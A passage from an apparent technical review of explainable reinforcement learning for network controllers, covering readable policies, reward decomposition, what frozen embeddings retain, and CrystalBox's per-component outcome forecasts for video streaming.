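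Trees with fixed actions are poorly suited to tasks that need smooth adjustments, because they can only approximate a smooth response in steps. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear maps solved simulated robot tasks like those on which Ringer and Tokic's trees did badly, so a loss with one readable form does not show that every readable form would lose as much. Within a single form, however, allowing more complexity usually improves performance. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which expresses scheduling policies as short programs, reports that deeper programs perform better but are harder to understand, and limits their depth to four.

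### Splitting the reward

Engineers can also make a controller's choices easier to explain without making the controller smaller. In many tasks, the reward is already a sum of meaningful parts. In video streaming, for example, these include picture quality, stalling and changes in quality. If the controller learns a separate action-value function Q_c for each part c and acts on their sum, an engineer can compare two bitrates part by part.

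van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one such method, HRA, to speed up learning. Each part of the reward often depends on only a few inputs, which makes its value function easier to learn than that of the total. HRA scored above human level on the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

The way the parts learn turns out to matter a great deal. After each step, HRA moves Q_c towards

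r_c + γ maxₐ′ Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is that part of the reward and s′ is the next state. Each part thus assumes that all later actions will serve it alone. In streaming, the quality part would assume the highest bitrate from then on, while the stalling part would assume whatever bitrate avoids stalls. Their sum would describe a stream that is always sharp and never stalls, which may be impossible on the actual connection.

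Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that a controller trained this way can perform arbitrarily badly, however long it trains. In one of their grid worlds, an HRA agent standing next to a treasure kept walking into a wall. Each part of its value function was calculated for a different future plan, so the total value of waiting included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere, even though taking the treasure would have ended the episode.

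Their alternative, decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value in the next state. It then moves every part towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

All parts now describe the same future. Adding their targets gives r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which is the target in ordinary Q-learning. When the values are stored in a table, the total therefore gets the same updates as it would without the split, and the extra detail does not reduce return. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each part also converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. With neural networks, the equivalence is no longer exact, because the parts may share weights and each has its own prediction error. In their experiments, the neural version still learned the optimal policy in the grid world and landed consistently in LunarLander. HRA failed in the grid world and got steadily worse in LunarLander.

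Other comparisons also found little or no loss. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write that splitting the reward should not reduce performance. They cite the Ms. Pac-Man result and their own check in a driving simulation, where HRA learned about as well as an undivided controller. The grid-world failure shows that splitting the reward with HRA can still reduce performance.

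Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects by shape and colour, using a shared next action as Juozapaitis and colleagues do. With the reward decomposed, the arm made the right choice 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.6% for ordinary Q-learning. The decomposed version used a separate network for each part of the reward, so the difference may come from extra capacity. The result, from ten runs, is better evidence that decomposition didn't reduce performance than that it improved it.

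These methods need a reward with known parts. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attempts to discover the parts automatically had reduced performance. These methods must also split the reward during training, so an operator with a finished controller would need to train a new one. The controller is still a neural network, and the parts show the rewards it predicts for an action but not which inputs led to that prediction.

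### Acting only on named concepts

A concept-bottleneck policy makes the inputs to the decision readable. One model turns the state into a list of named concepts, usually yes-or-no properties such as "the buffer is below five seconds", and a second model chooses the action from that list alone. A person can check the list and correct a mistaken entry while the system is running.

The risk is that two states with the same list may need different actions. If the only buffer concept is "below five seconds", the controller cannot distinguish six seconds of video from forty. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to limit the possible loss. Let ε be the largest difference in the optimal value of any action between two states that share the same list. The best concept policy then loses at most

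2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best unrestricted policy.

This limit depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Suppose ε is 0.02 in a streaming task where the best possible reward per chunk is 4.3. With γ = 0.9, an endless perfect stream has a return of 43, and the limit on the loss is 4. With Pensieve's γ of 0.99, the perfect return is 430 and the limit is 400. The actual loss may be far smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee is almost useless when γ is this high.

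Raman and colleagues also built an algorithm that selects a small set of concepts from a longer list. It uses estimated action values to find pairs of states that require different actions, then picks concepts that tell those states apart. With a quarter of the available concepts and no errors in detecting them, the selected sets beat the best of three simpler selection methods in four of five tasks, by 5% in a boxing game, 28% in a grid world with a locked door, 44% in insulin dosing, and 159% in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart). Because the comparison does not include an unrestricted network, these percentages show the benefit of choosing concepts well but not how much performance is lost by using concepts.

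Raman and colleagues' other results give a better idea of that cost. They scaled returns from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest return in that task. In CartPole, a policy with two concepts scored at most 38. With three concepts, it scored 77 when the concept detector was 95% accurate, but no policy scored above 43 when accuracy was only 85%. In the grid world, 95% accuracy was enough to score 93, but it was not enough for near-optimal control in Pong or insulin dosing.

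CartPole has only four inputs, and Kohler and colleagues found that small readable policies almost always match neural networks on problems of this kind. The low scores must therefore come largely from the information the concepts leave out. Each concept records only whether a measurement is above or below a threshold, and the policy receives just two or three concepts. In CartPole, a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons turned the concepts into actions, so the policies were not especially readable either.

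Richer representations of concepts can reduce the loss of accuracy. In image classification, where incomplete lists of concepts also lower accuracy, *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) represented each concept by a vector of numbers instead of a single yes-or-no value, and reached accuracy similar to or better than that of ordinary networks. However, this makes the model less readable, because the vectors can carry more information than the concepts' names convey. A reader who sees "large bird: yes" does not see everything the classifier used.

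### When to expect a cost

The evidence supports the careful form of Rudin's first claim, that a trade-off is not inevitable, since trees matched large networks on LunarLander and several driving tasks. It does not support the stronger view that readable controllers generally perform as well, given the losses on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the failure on Seaquest. Kohler and colleagues also discuss a proof that small oblique trees can solve a class of mazes optimally, but they object that nobody had shown such trees to be readable. It is also unclear whether the LunarLander tree, which has eight inputs in every leaf, is readable.

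Readable policies are more likely to lose return when the state is larger. They passed with 17 inputs on HalfCheetah and 20 on Pong, but not with 180 on Seaquest. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict readability scores from the properties of a task, the number of inputs was the most useful property by either measure. But those scores reflect how long or slow good policies are, not how much return they lose.

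The loss in performance may depend more on how many inputs matter than on how many there are. In one ring-road task, the state contained the position and speed of 22 vehicles, 44 numbers in all, yet a tree with two inputs per leaf performed as well as the networks. Pensieve's state has 25 numbers when there are six bitrates, so the size of the state alone is no reason to expect a large loss. A small loss could still matter to an operator who counts a 0.1% gain in bitrate as a success, and few of these experiments could have detected a loss that small.

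The quality of the inputs can matter more than their number. A readable policy has a good chance of performing well when its inputs are accurate measurements with a clear meaning, such as buffer level or speed, which is also Rudin's condition. It is likely to lose performance when the inputs are coarse, incomplete or often wrong, as the CartPole results show. The Atari trees could be short because other software had already located the objects. If a neural network has to locate them from raw images, only the last step of the decision is readable.

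A longer horizon should also increase the performance loss, because a copy's errors accumulate and the upper limit on a concept policy's loss grows rapidly as γ approaches 1. None of these experiments varied the horizon on a fixed task, so the case for this factor is still mainly theoretical.

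## What do a frozen controller's internal features contain, and what do they leave out?

Explainers that leave a controller frozen either query it from outside or, like CrystalBox and the concept-based method Agua, read its embedding φ(s). The embedding may be easier to learn from than the raw state, but training doesn't require it to keep information the controller doesn't need for choosing actions.

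### What outside queries can show

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a single action by changing one variable of the state at a time and searching outwards until the controller picks a different action. The search returns the surrounding region of states in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes that alter the action. For a trained taxi controller, the region for "pick up the passenger" contained three states, which differed only in the destination, while the region for "drive south" contained 125. These answers are exact because they come from the controller itself. However, the search needs discrete variables chosen by a person, takes longer as the region grows, and does not show what the controller would gain from the action.

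Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, infer a controller's priorities from recorded runs. They fit a linear model of the system near one operating point, then find the weights on tracking error and control effort that would make the recorded actions optimal. They tested this on conventional controllers with known weights, not on neural networks. For a controller that planned ten steps ahead with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 on its two state variables, the method recovered 0.265 and 0.112. For a controller with the same weights that planned only five steps ahead, it recovered 0.014 and 0.041, reversing their order, but these weights matched the controller's behaviour better than the true ones did. The recovered weights therefore describe priorities consistent with the controller's behaviour near that operating point, which can differ from the priorities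 the designer set.

Both methods suit an operator who has no access to the network's internals, but they cannot show what information the network extracts from its inputs when making a decision.

### Why start from the embedding?

One reason is that an embedding can be much smaller than the input. A controller that reads a 64 × 64 colour image receives 12,288 numbers, so a linear explainer needs 12,288 weights for each quantity it predicts from the pixels, but only 128 if it works from an embedding of 128 numbers. Pensieve's embedding is about five times larger than its state, so any advantage of using it must come from the processing that the encoder has already done.

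Some of that processing may combine measurements over time. For example, throughput over the last eight chunks could rise steadily from 1 to 4 megabits per second or fall from 4 to 1. The average is the same in both cases, but playback is more likely to stall when throughput is falling. An explainer that starts from the raw measurements has to learn this difference from its own examples, while an encoder trained on many more decisions may already represent the trend. Patel and colleagues give a related reason for using embeddings in CrystalBox: they noticed less variance early in the predictor's training.

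An embedding may also reflect the distinctions that matter to the controller. In *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) trained a network to land a simulated spacecraft from images by copying an expert controller. During training, the image features gathered into four clusters, one for each available action, and the spread within each cluster became tiny compared with the distance between clusters. In a block-pushing task with continuous actions, the features clustered by the direction in which the block still had to move and turn. Qi and colleagues divided these directions into eight classes. When they used 64 or 216 classes instead, they still found clustering, but it was weaker.

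These networks learned by imitation, so the result may not carry over fully to controllers trained on reward. If it does, it helps an explainer of actions, because states that the controller treats alike lie close together. But if the clustering in the landing task were complete, every state in a cluster would have the same embedding, and an explainer could recover only the action from it.

### What no explainer can recover

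Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If the encoder computes φ(s) from the state alone, then for any future outcome Y, such as the amount of stalling,

I(φ(s); Y) ≤ I(s; Y)

The embedding is computed from the raw state, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information, though it can make the existing information easier to use. With unlimited data and a flexible enough explainer, the embedding can therefore never do better than the raw state. It has an advantage only when data or computing power is limited, which is always the case in practice.

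An encoder can discard information that the explainer needs. In an invented example, two streaming states call for the same bitrate, but the return component for stalling is −0.02 in one and −0.20 in the other. The controller can choose the right bitrate without distinguishing them, and its encoder gives them the same embedding. Any explainer that reads only the embedding must therefore make the same prediction for both. If the states are equally common, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two values, −0.11, which is off by 0.09 in each state and gives a squared error of 0.0081. More data will make the estimate of the average more precise but will not remove this error.

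In general, if Q_c(s,a) is the return component that the explainer predicts, the lowest possible average squared error is

E[Var(Q_c(s,a) | φ(s))]

This is the variance of the true values among states that share an embedding, averaged over all embeddings. A low average can hide a serious mistake. If the safer state makes up 90% of cases, the best prediction becomes −0.038 and the average squared error falls to about 0.003, but in the riskier state the explainer predicts less than a fifth of the true stalling penalty.

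Patel and colleagues expect CrystalBox's predictions to converge to the controller's true action values. Because the predictor takes embeddings as input, this can happen only if states with different values have different embeddings.

Neural networks rarely give two different states identical embeddings; more often, the embeddings differ very slightly. If the two states above differed by 0.001 in a single activation, an explainer could tell them apart, but its output would have to change 180 times as fast as that activation. Learning such a steep function takes many examples from both states, which would eliminate the sample savings that justified using the embedding.

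### Preserving actions or preserving values

Researchers studied which states a learner can safely merge long before anyone used embeddings for explanation. A rule for merging states is called a state abstraction. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defined five types, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises them. The table lists them from the most cautious to the most aggressive. Q* stands for the action values of an optimal policy.

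| What the abstraction preserves | What merged states must have in common |
|---|---|
| The model | Rewards and the chances of reaching each merged group, for every action |
| Values under any policy | Q(s,a) for every policy and action |
| Optimal values | Q*(s,a) for every action |
| The best action and its value | The best action and its Q* |
| The best action only | The best action |

An abstraction of the last type is enough to act well, and it may merge the two streaming states in the example. The type above it preserves the value of the best action but not the values of the alternatives, which is a problem for an explainer that compares the chosen action with a counterfactual one.

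Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world whose state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, but it is never the best action. An abstraction that preserves optimal values must keep the position and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value needs only the position, and one that preserves just the best action needs only X. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, there are 10,000 combinations at every position. An abstraction that preserves optimal values must sort these into 100 groups, one for each colour, while one that preserves just the best action can treat them all alike. An explainer that uses an embedding with no colour information cannot predict the penalty for changing the colour.

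Even an abstraction that preserves optimal values may not preserve return components. Suppose that, for one bitrate, one state has a quality return of 3.00 and a stalling return of −0.02, while another has 3.18 and −0.20. Both total 2.98. If the totals also match for every other bitrate, an abstraction that preserves only totals may merge the two states, although one involves ten times as much stalling. A frozen controller is also rarely optimal, and an explainer needs values under the policy the controller follows. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) gives separate conditions for merging states when the aim is to estimate the value of a given policy. One sufficient condition for preserving a return component is that, for every action, merged states have the same immediate reward for that component and the same probability of moving to each merged group.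 Later choices then add no difference, because the controller acts the same way in states with the same embedding.

The training method affects which of these distinctions an encoder has to keep. If a network outputs correct optimal action values, its embedding must preserve them, because the head computes them from the embedding alone. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) proves that if such an embedding is also sufficient to predict the next embedding, the expected reward can be computed from it too, as the action's value minus the expected discounted value of the best next action. Pensieve's policy network outputs only bitrate probabilities, so its last layers don't have to preserve action values.

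Real embeddings fit these definitions only approximately. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions are of little use where no two situations are identical, and study merging similar states instead. How much accuracy an explainer loses then depends on how much the merged states differ in the quantity it predicts. If the stalling returns in a merged group differ by at most δ, predicting the midpoint of their range is never wrong by more than δ/2.

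### What actors and critics encode

The theory shows only what an encoder may discard. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measures what trained encoders actually discard, using controllers with two parts. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates future return and helps to train the actor, like the second network in Pensieve's training. The two can share an encoder or have one each.

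Garcin and colleagues use an invented assembly line to show why the actor and critic might need different features. An agent inspects parts and accepts or rejects each one, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. The actor needs just two embeddings, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic needs the number of parts left, because that determines how much reward is still available. The most compact embedding that serves the critic doesn't include whether the current part is defective, so an actor relying on it alone could do no better than reject everything.

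They then trained agents with three related algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and on simulated robots with distracting videos in the background. Each Procgen agent learned from 200 levels. After training, Garcin and colleagues sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated how much information the embeddings carried about four things. The table gives the Procgen results for PPO, a widely used algorithm, as changes from an agent with a shared encoder.

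| Information in the embedding | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action links two successive embeddings | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two embeddings come from successive steps | −96% | +324% |

Most of these differences match the assembly line. The actor's features specialise in actions and carry almost no information about how one moment leads to the next. The critic's features carry far more of that information, but less about which action the agent took.

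The actor's information about return increased, an apparent exception that Garcin and colleagues attribute to the data. A separate critic led the agent to situations in which the images themselves revealed more about future return. The actor kept almost the same share of this information with its own encoder (about 90%) as with a shared one (about 89%), while the separate critic kept about 94%. The gap between the separate actor and critic was much larger for information about the level, of which the actor kept 52% and the critic 88%.

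These actors discarded much less information about return than the theory allows. That is encouraging for explainers that use an actor's embedding, but the figures are rough. Some estimates showed more information in the embedding than in the images it was computed from, which is impossible, so Garcin and colleagues capped the shares at 100%. They also measured information about total return, not its components, and the missing 10% could be concentrated in rare states such as those just before a stall.

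### Which network and which layer to read

Separate encoders are likely to remain common because they outperformed a shared encoder with four times as many parameters in these experiments. To explain a controller with separate encoders, an engineer has to choose which of the two networks to examine.

An explainer meant to show what the controller responded to should use the actor's features, because the critic takes no part in choosing actions after training. A critic's embedding might show clearly that the buffer is about to run out, even though the actor's choice depended on throughput and not on the buffer. An explainer meant to predict what will happen after an action can use any source that helps, because the outcome depends on the system as well as the controller. The critic may then be the better choice, if the operator still has it. But its features carry more information about individual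 training levels, so an explainer could memorise those levels instead of learning a general pattern. The engineer should therefore test the explainer on levels, or network recordings, that neither it nor the controller has seen.

The choice of layer involves a similar compromise. In a network where each layer reads only the one before it, the data-processing inequality applies at every step:

I(s; Y) ≥ I(h₁; Y) ≥ … ≥ I(φ(s); Y) ≥ I(π(s); Y)

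Here h₁ is the output of the first layer and π(s) is the final set of action probabilities. Early layers keep more information, but in a form closer to the raw measurements. The last hidden layer is the most processed and holds everything the head can use, but information may be lost well before that layer. Qi and colleagues found clusters in features that a further network still had to turn into actions.

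An engineer can check for lost information by training the same kind of explainer on the raw state, on an early layer and on the embedding φ(s), then comparing their errors on new data. If the raw state gives clearly better predictions, the embedding has lost information or made it hard to extract. The explainer can also take both the state and the embedding as input. It is then no longer limited to the information in the embedding, but it loses some of the size savings and may rely on inputs that the controller does not use. A small model called a probe can test whether an embedding contains information about a chosen property, but not whether the controller uses that information.

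### Controllers with memory

Some controllers don't receive a full history at each step as Pensieve does. A recurrent network instead keeps a memory and updates it with each new input:

mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the latest input, mₜ is the memory after reading it, and u is the update that the network has learned. Suppose a recurrent streaming controller receives only the latest throughput, 2 megabits per second. The connection may have been steady at 2, or it may have just fallen from 6. The input is the same in both cases, but the memory can differ, and so can the best bitrate. An explainer that reads only xₜ can't distinguish these cases, even if the controller can. By the data-processing inequality, the memory still can't contain more information about the future than the whole input history does, but it can contain more than the latest input.

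In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate action values in mazes and hill-walking tasks where the agent cannot observe the full state. They compared each network's memory with the belief, the probability of each possible true state given everything observed so far. During training, the memory gained information about the variables that mattered for control and lost information about those that did not. Networks that could hold more of the relevant information also earned higher returns. A memory is therefore a good source for explaining what the controller responds to, but it may lack details that matter to an operator but not for control.

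To explain a recurrent controller, an engineer has to record its memory at every step while it runs, because the memory can't be reconstructed from a single input. In a counterfactual question, changing the latest throughput but not the memory describes a sudden change in the connection, not a connection that had always been different. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, carries its memory from step to step in two vectors but usually sends only one to the head. An explainer that reads only that vector can miss information that the network is storing for a later decision.

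## How can frozen features be used to predict what an action will lead to?

An engineer can train a second network that takes a frozen embedding as input and predicts the consequences of an action. CrystalBox, which Patel and colleagues built for network controllers, makes a separate prediction for each part of the reward. An operator can then see, for example, that a higher bitrate would probably improve picture quality slightly but cause more stalling. Methods that split the reward during training allow similar comparisons but require a new controller, whereas CrystalBox works with one that is already trained.

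### Two similar states, two different bitrates

Patel and colleagues introduce the method with two states from a video stream. In both, chunk sizes and download times have recently jumped while the buffer has held steady. The controller picks a medium bitrate in the first state and a high bitrate in the second. They used LIME, which queries the controller from outside, to find the inputs that mattered most for each bitrate. For both bitrates in both states, these were recent download times, recent chunk sizes and the buffer level. An operator can't tell from this list why the controller chose the medium bitrate in the first state but not in the second.

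For the first state, Patel and colleagues report these forecasts from CrystalBox:

| Bitrate | Quality | Quality change | Stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 16.65 | −0.87 | −6.3 |
| High | 16.84 | −0.84 | −6.7 |

The high bitrate gains 0.19 in quality and 0.03 from smoother playback, but it loses 0.4 through extra stalling, so the medium bitrate has the higher total. In the second state, CrystalBox forecasts no such stalling penalty, so the high bitrate's better picture gives it the higher total.

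The rounded figures add up to 9.48 and 9.30, while Patel and colleagues give totals of 9.48 and 9.37, so the totals for the two bitrates differ by only 1% to 2%. A forecasting error of that size in one component could reverse the comparison.

LIME's failure in this example does not establish that other input-based methods would also fail. Patel and colleagues tested only LIME and offer the broader claim as a hypothesis. The controller computes its action from the state, so some difference between the two states, however small, must account for the different choices. CrystalBox shows a difference in expected stalling but not the input that produced it. A search for the smallest input change that flips the action, like the one Elashkin and Grumberg built, might have found that input.

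*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes a controller's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. It shows that explanations can mislead when researchers confuse the three. LIME explains behaviour by showing which inputs the controller's choice is sensitive to, while CrystalBox predicts outcomes.

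### Why the future is hard to simulate

For each part c of the reward, CrystalBox estimates

Q_c(s,a) = E[r_c,₀ + γr_c,₁ + γ²r_c,₂ + …]

Here r_c,₀ is what that part of the reward contributes immediately after action a in state s, and the later terms are its contributions while the controller follows its usual policy. The symbol E stands for the average over possible futures. The explanation is the list of these values:

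X(s,a) = [Q_quality, Q_change, Q_stalling]

The values add up to the ordinary action value Q(s,a), because the reward is the sum of its parts.

Computing the average directly would require a model of future network conditions. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) call a system "input-driven" when what happens next depends partly on an outside process that the controller does not influence. In streaming, that process is the state of the network.

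Their simplest example is a program that assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers. Its only input is the lengths of the two queues, and the best policy is to pick the shorter one. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good decision, the queues grow and the return is poor, while a bad decision followed by few jobs may bring a high return. The current state is therefore a poor predictor of any single future return. When Mao and colleagues took the actual sequence of arrivals into account during training, the variance of the training signal fell by a factor of 50, and the trained controller received 33% more reward.

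Training programs can predict what an action will lead to because they replay recordings, called traces, in which the next network condition is the next entry. A deployed controller has no recording of future conditions. To generate plausible futures for a video stream, an explainer would have to model the traffic of the wider internet. Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a network learn the average result from many replayed traces.

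### Training the predictor

CrystalBox needs a frozen controller, a simulator and a set of traces. Training has five steps:

1. The simulator replays traces while the controller acts. In 85% of the data, the controller makes every choice. In the other 15%, the simulator imposes an exploratory first action and the controller takes over afterwards, which supplies examples of counterfactual actions.
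2. For each starting state and action, the program adds up the discounted rewards separately for each component. It stops after five steps and counts everything later as zero. Overlapping windows would share most of their rewards, so the program leaves a gap of five steps before it starts the next one.
3. The program rescales the totals to a range from 0 to 1, because the components can differ by orders of magnitude.
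4. The predictor takes the embedding φ(s) and the action as input. Several shared layers process them, and a separate branch then forecasts each component.
5. After training the whole predictor, the program freezes the shared layers and adjusts only the branches, at a lower learning rate.

The controller's weights stay fixed throughout. Patel and colleagues wanted to avoid changing the controller or its training, and when they later tested joint training, it did not produce a better explainer.

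They describe the training loss in two different ways. In the main text of the published paper it is the squared error, (G_c − m)², where G_c is the total from one replayed future and m is the forecast. In the appendix to the extended version, the predictor outputs both a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and training minimises

log σ + (G_c − m)² / 2σ²

This second loss, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian distribution without its constant term, penalises an error less where outcomes vary widely. It would also let an operator see how much outcomes vary, but the published explanations contain only the averages. σ measures the spread of possible futures, not the likely error in the forecast of their average.

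### An invented example

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. The medium bitrate earns 0.6 for quality at each of five steps and never stalls. The high bitrate earns 0.9 at each step but causes a stall one step later, with a penalty of 2. The five discount weights, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, add up to about 4.10. Leaving out changes in quality, the forecasts are:

| Bitrate | Quality | Stalling | Total |
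|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2.46 | 0 | 2.46 |
| High | 3.69 | −1.80 | 1.89 |

The high bitrate is ahead by 1.23 on quality and behind by 1.80 on stalling, so it loses because of the stall.

The forecast of −1.80 could come from a certain stall with a penalty of 2 at the next step, a 50% chance of a stall with a penalty of 4 at the next step, or a certain stall with a penalty of about 2.47 three steps from now. An operator might react quite differently to each, but cannot tell from the forecast alone when the stall will happen or how likely it is.

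A forecast that stops after five steps can also miss a stall altogether. Suppose the player has 30 seconds of video in its buffer and keeps choosing a bitrate twice as high as the connection can carry. Each four-second chunk then takes eight seconds to download, so the buffer shrinks by four seconds per chunk. Playback first stalls during the seventh download, so a five-step forecast shows no stall.

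Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, give an upper limit on what such a cut-off can leave out. If the outcome at each step lies between −1 and 1, the part beyond H steps is at most

γᴴ / (1 − γ)

For five steps, this is 5.9 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, and 95 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99, the value Pensieve uses.

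Those are worst cases, and there are good reasons to sum rewards over only a few steps. Longer sums vary more from one future to the next, which makes them harder to learn. Later rewards also affect a comparison of two actions only if they differ between them, and after a few chunks the controller may have brought the stream to much the same state either way. Patel and colleagues argue that five steps are enough because the effects of an action in their systems usually appear quickly. This is plainly true of picture quality, which changes with the next chunk, but less certain for stalling when the buffer is large. Their statement that CrystalBox converges to the controller's true action values can hold only for the five-step version of those values.

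### How accurate were the forecasts?

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox on two controllers. The first, maguro, picks bitrates on Puffer, a public platform for streaming research, and was the best learned or hand-written controller there. The second, the congestion controller Aurora, can choose any sending rate in a range. The researchers compared the forecasts with the outcomes of new simulations, using traces not used in training.

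The two baselines simulate possible futures on request. Naive sampling picks a random trace from the training data and runs the controller on it. Distribution-aware sampling sorts the traces into clusters, finds the cluster that best matches current conditions, and picks a trace from it. CrystalBox had the lowest error on all three reward components for both controllers, for both chosen and counterfactual actions.

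The main streaming results come from slow connections. On the full set of traces, CrystalBox still came first, but the gaps between methods were smaller because they all did well. Most connections in the data were fast enough for the highest bitrate, which makes the future easy to predict.

The error scores can rank the methods but cannot show how accurate any of them is. Each test compares a forecast of the average future with a single simulated future. If m is the forecast and Q_c the true average, the expected squared error is

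E[(G_c − m)²] = Var(G_c) + (Q_c − m)²

Suppose a stall with a penalty of 2 happens half the time. The perfect forecast is −1, yet its squared error is 1 in every test because each simulated future contains either a full stall or none. This variance affects all the methods equally, so the comparison between them is fair. But an operator can't tell from the scores whether the forecasts are precise enough to separate two bitrates whose totals differ by 1% or 2%. Averaging many simulations from the same state would give a better estimate of the forecasts' precision.

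CrystalBox was also faster than sampling, taking under 10 milliseconds per forecast rather than at least 50. This could matter for controllers that act more often than a video player. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of mobile-network control, puts the time available for some decisions and their explanations at 10 milliseconds to one second, so sampling would be too slow for the fastest of these.

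### Alerts and false alarms

Patel and colleagues also turned the forecasts into warnings. They set a threshold for each component, such as −0.25 for the rescaled stalling return, and raised an alert whenever the forecast fell below it. They then checked whether the simulated return crossed the same threshold.

For the controllers' own choices in streaming, CrystalBox detected most large quality drops and long stalls and raised few false alarms. The sampling methods missed every long stall. They did better at detecting large changes in quality, but with more false alarms. For counterfactual bitrates, CrystalBox detected many more quality drops and stalls than the sampling methods, but its false-positive rate was about 5% higher. For counterfactual sending rates, it detected drops in throughput and rises in delay well but raised many false alarms about packet loss.

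When an event is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose long stalls follow 1% of decisions, and an alert system catches 90% of them but also goes off in 5% of safe cases. In 10,000 decisions it will raise 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so about 85% of its warnings will be wrong. An operator would have to know how common the event is before setting the threshold.

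False alarms do more harm if alerts trigger automatic action. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, in *Towards Future-Based Explanations for Deep RL Network Controllers*, propose switching to a reliable, well-tested controller whenever the forecast looks dangerous. The learned controller's weights would stay frozen, but the combined system would behave differently from the original, and each false alarm would replace a good decision with a more cautious one. The paper also lists robustness to noise, attacks and changing conditions as an unsolved problem. This is a serious gap for a safety mechanism, because warnings are most useful when conditions are unusual.

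### Tuning the reward

Forecasts can also help engineers choose the weights in a reward. Patel and colleagues studied a streaming controller that lowered the bitrate even when conditions looked good. For each such case, they compared the forecasts for lowering the bitrate and for keeping it steady, then recorded which reward component differed most. With a weight of 100 on stalling, that component was usually stalling, which suggested that the weight was too high. With weights of 25 and 10, the controller lowered the bitrate less often in these situations, and stalling was less often the component that differed most.

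Picking the component with the largest difference can give the wrong answer. Suppose lowering the bitrate loses 0.5 in quality but gains 0.3 from less stalling and 0.3 from avoiding a bigger drop later. The lower bitrate is better by 0.1 overall, but the largest difference is the loss in quality. Juozapaitis and colleagues had already proposed a safer summary for controllers trained with a split reward. Their "minimal sufficient explanation", which Saulières describes as a more compact form of the full comparison, lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here it would list both the reduced stalling and the avoided drop.

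### Does the embedding make the forecasts better?

Patel and colleagues write that using the embedding φ(s) instead of the raw state reduces variance early in training, but they do not report a test of this. One could test it by training the same predictor on the raw state, with the same examples, and comparing the two predictors' errors as the amount of data grows.

The extended version of the paper cites two other results as support. The first is that distribution-aware sampling beat naive sampling by a wide margin, but that method matches traces to the network conditions observed in the current state and never uses the embedding. Its success shows that information about the current situation improves forecasts, which would also favour a predictor trained on the raw state. The second is CrystalBox's speed, but most of that comes from not having to run simulations. A small network that takes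 Pensieve's 25 inputs, for instance, would also be fast.

The embedding may reduce the variance of the trained predictor, meaning how much its forecasts would change if the engineer collected a different set of examples. It cannot make the future less uncertain, because it holds no more information than the raw state. The reduction in variance has to be large enough to make up for any information the encoder has lost.

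The size of that loss probably depends on how the controller was trained. Patel and colleagues justify reusing the embedding partly by noting that the controller learned it to predict both actions and values. This is true if the actor and critic share an encoder, but less certain if they have separate encoders, which Garcin and colleagues found extract different information. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) provides more direct evidence for caution. In tasks where a controller had to reach a specified goal, representations that kept the information needed to choose actions tended to succeed even when they had discarded details that affected the value. Good control therefore doesn't guarantee that an embedding will support good forecasts.

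### Are replayed traces unbiased?

Patel and colleagues attribute CrystalBox's accuracy to its training data, which they call unbiased by construction because the traces are real samples of network conditions. Their reasoning assumes that the traces would have been the same whatever the controller had done. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption fails for video streaming.

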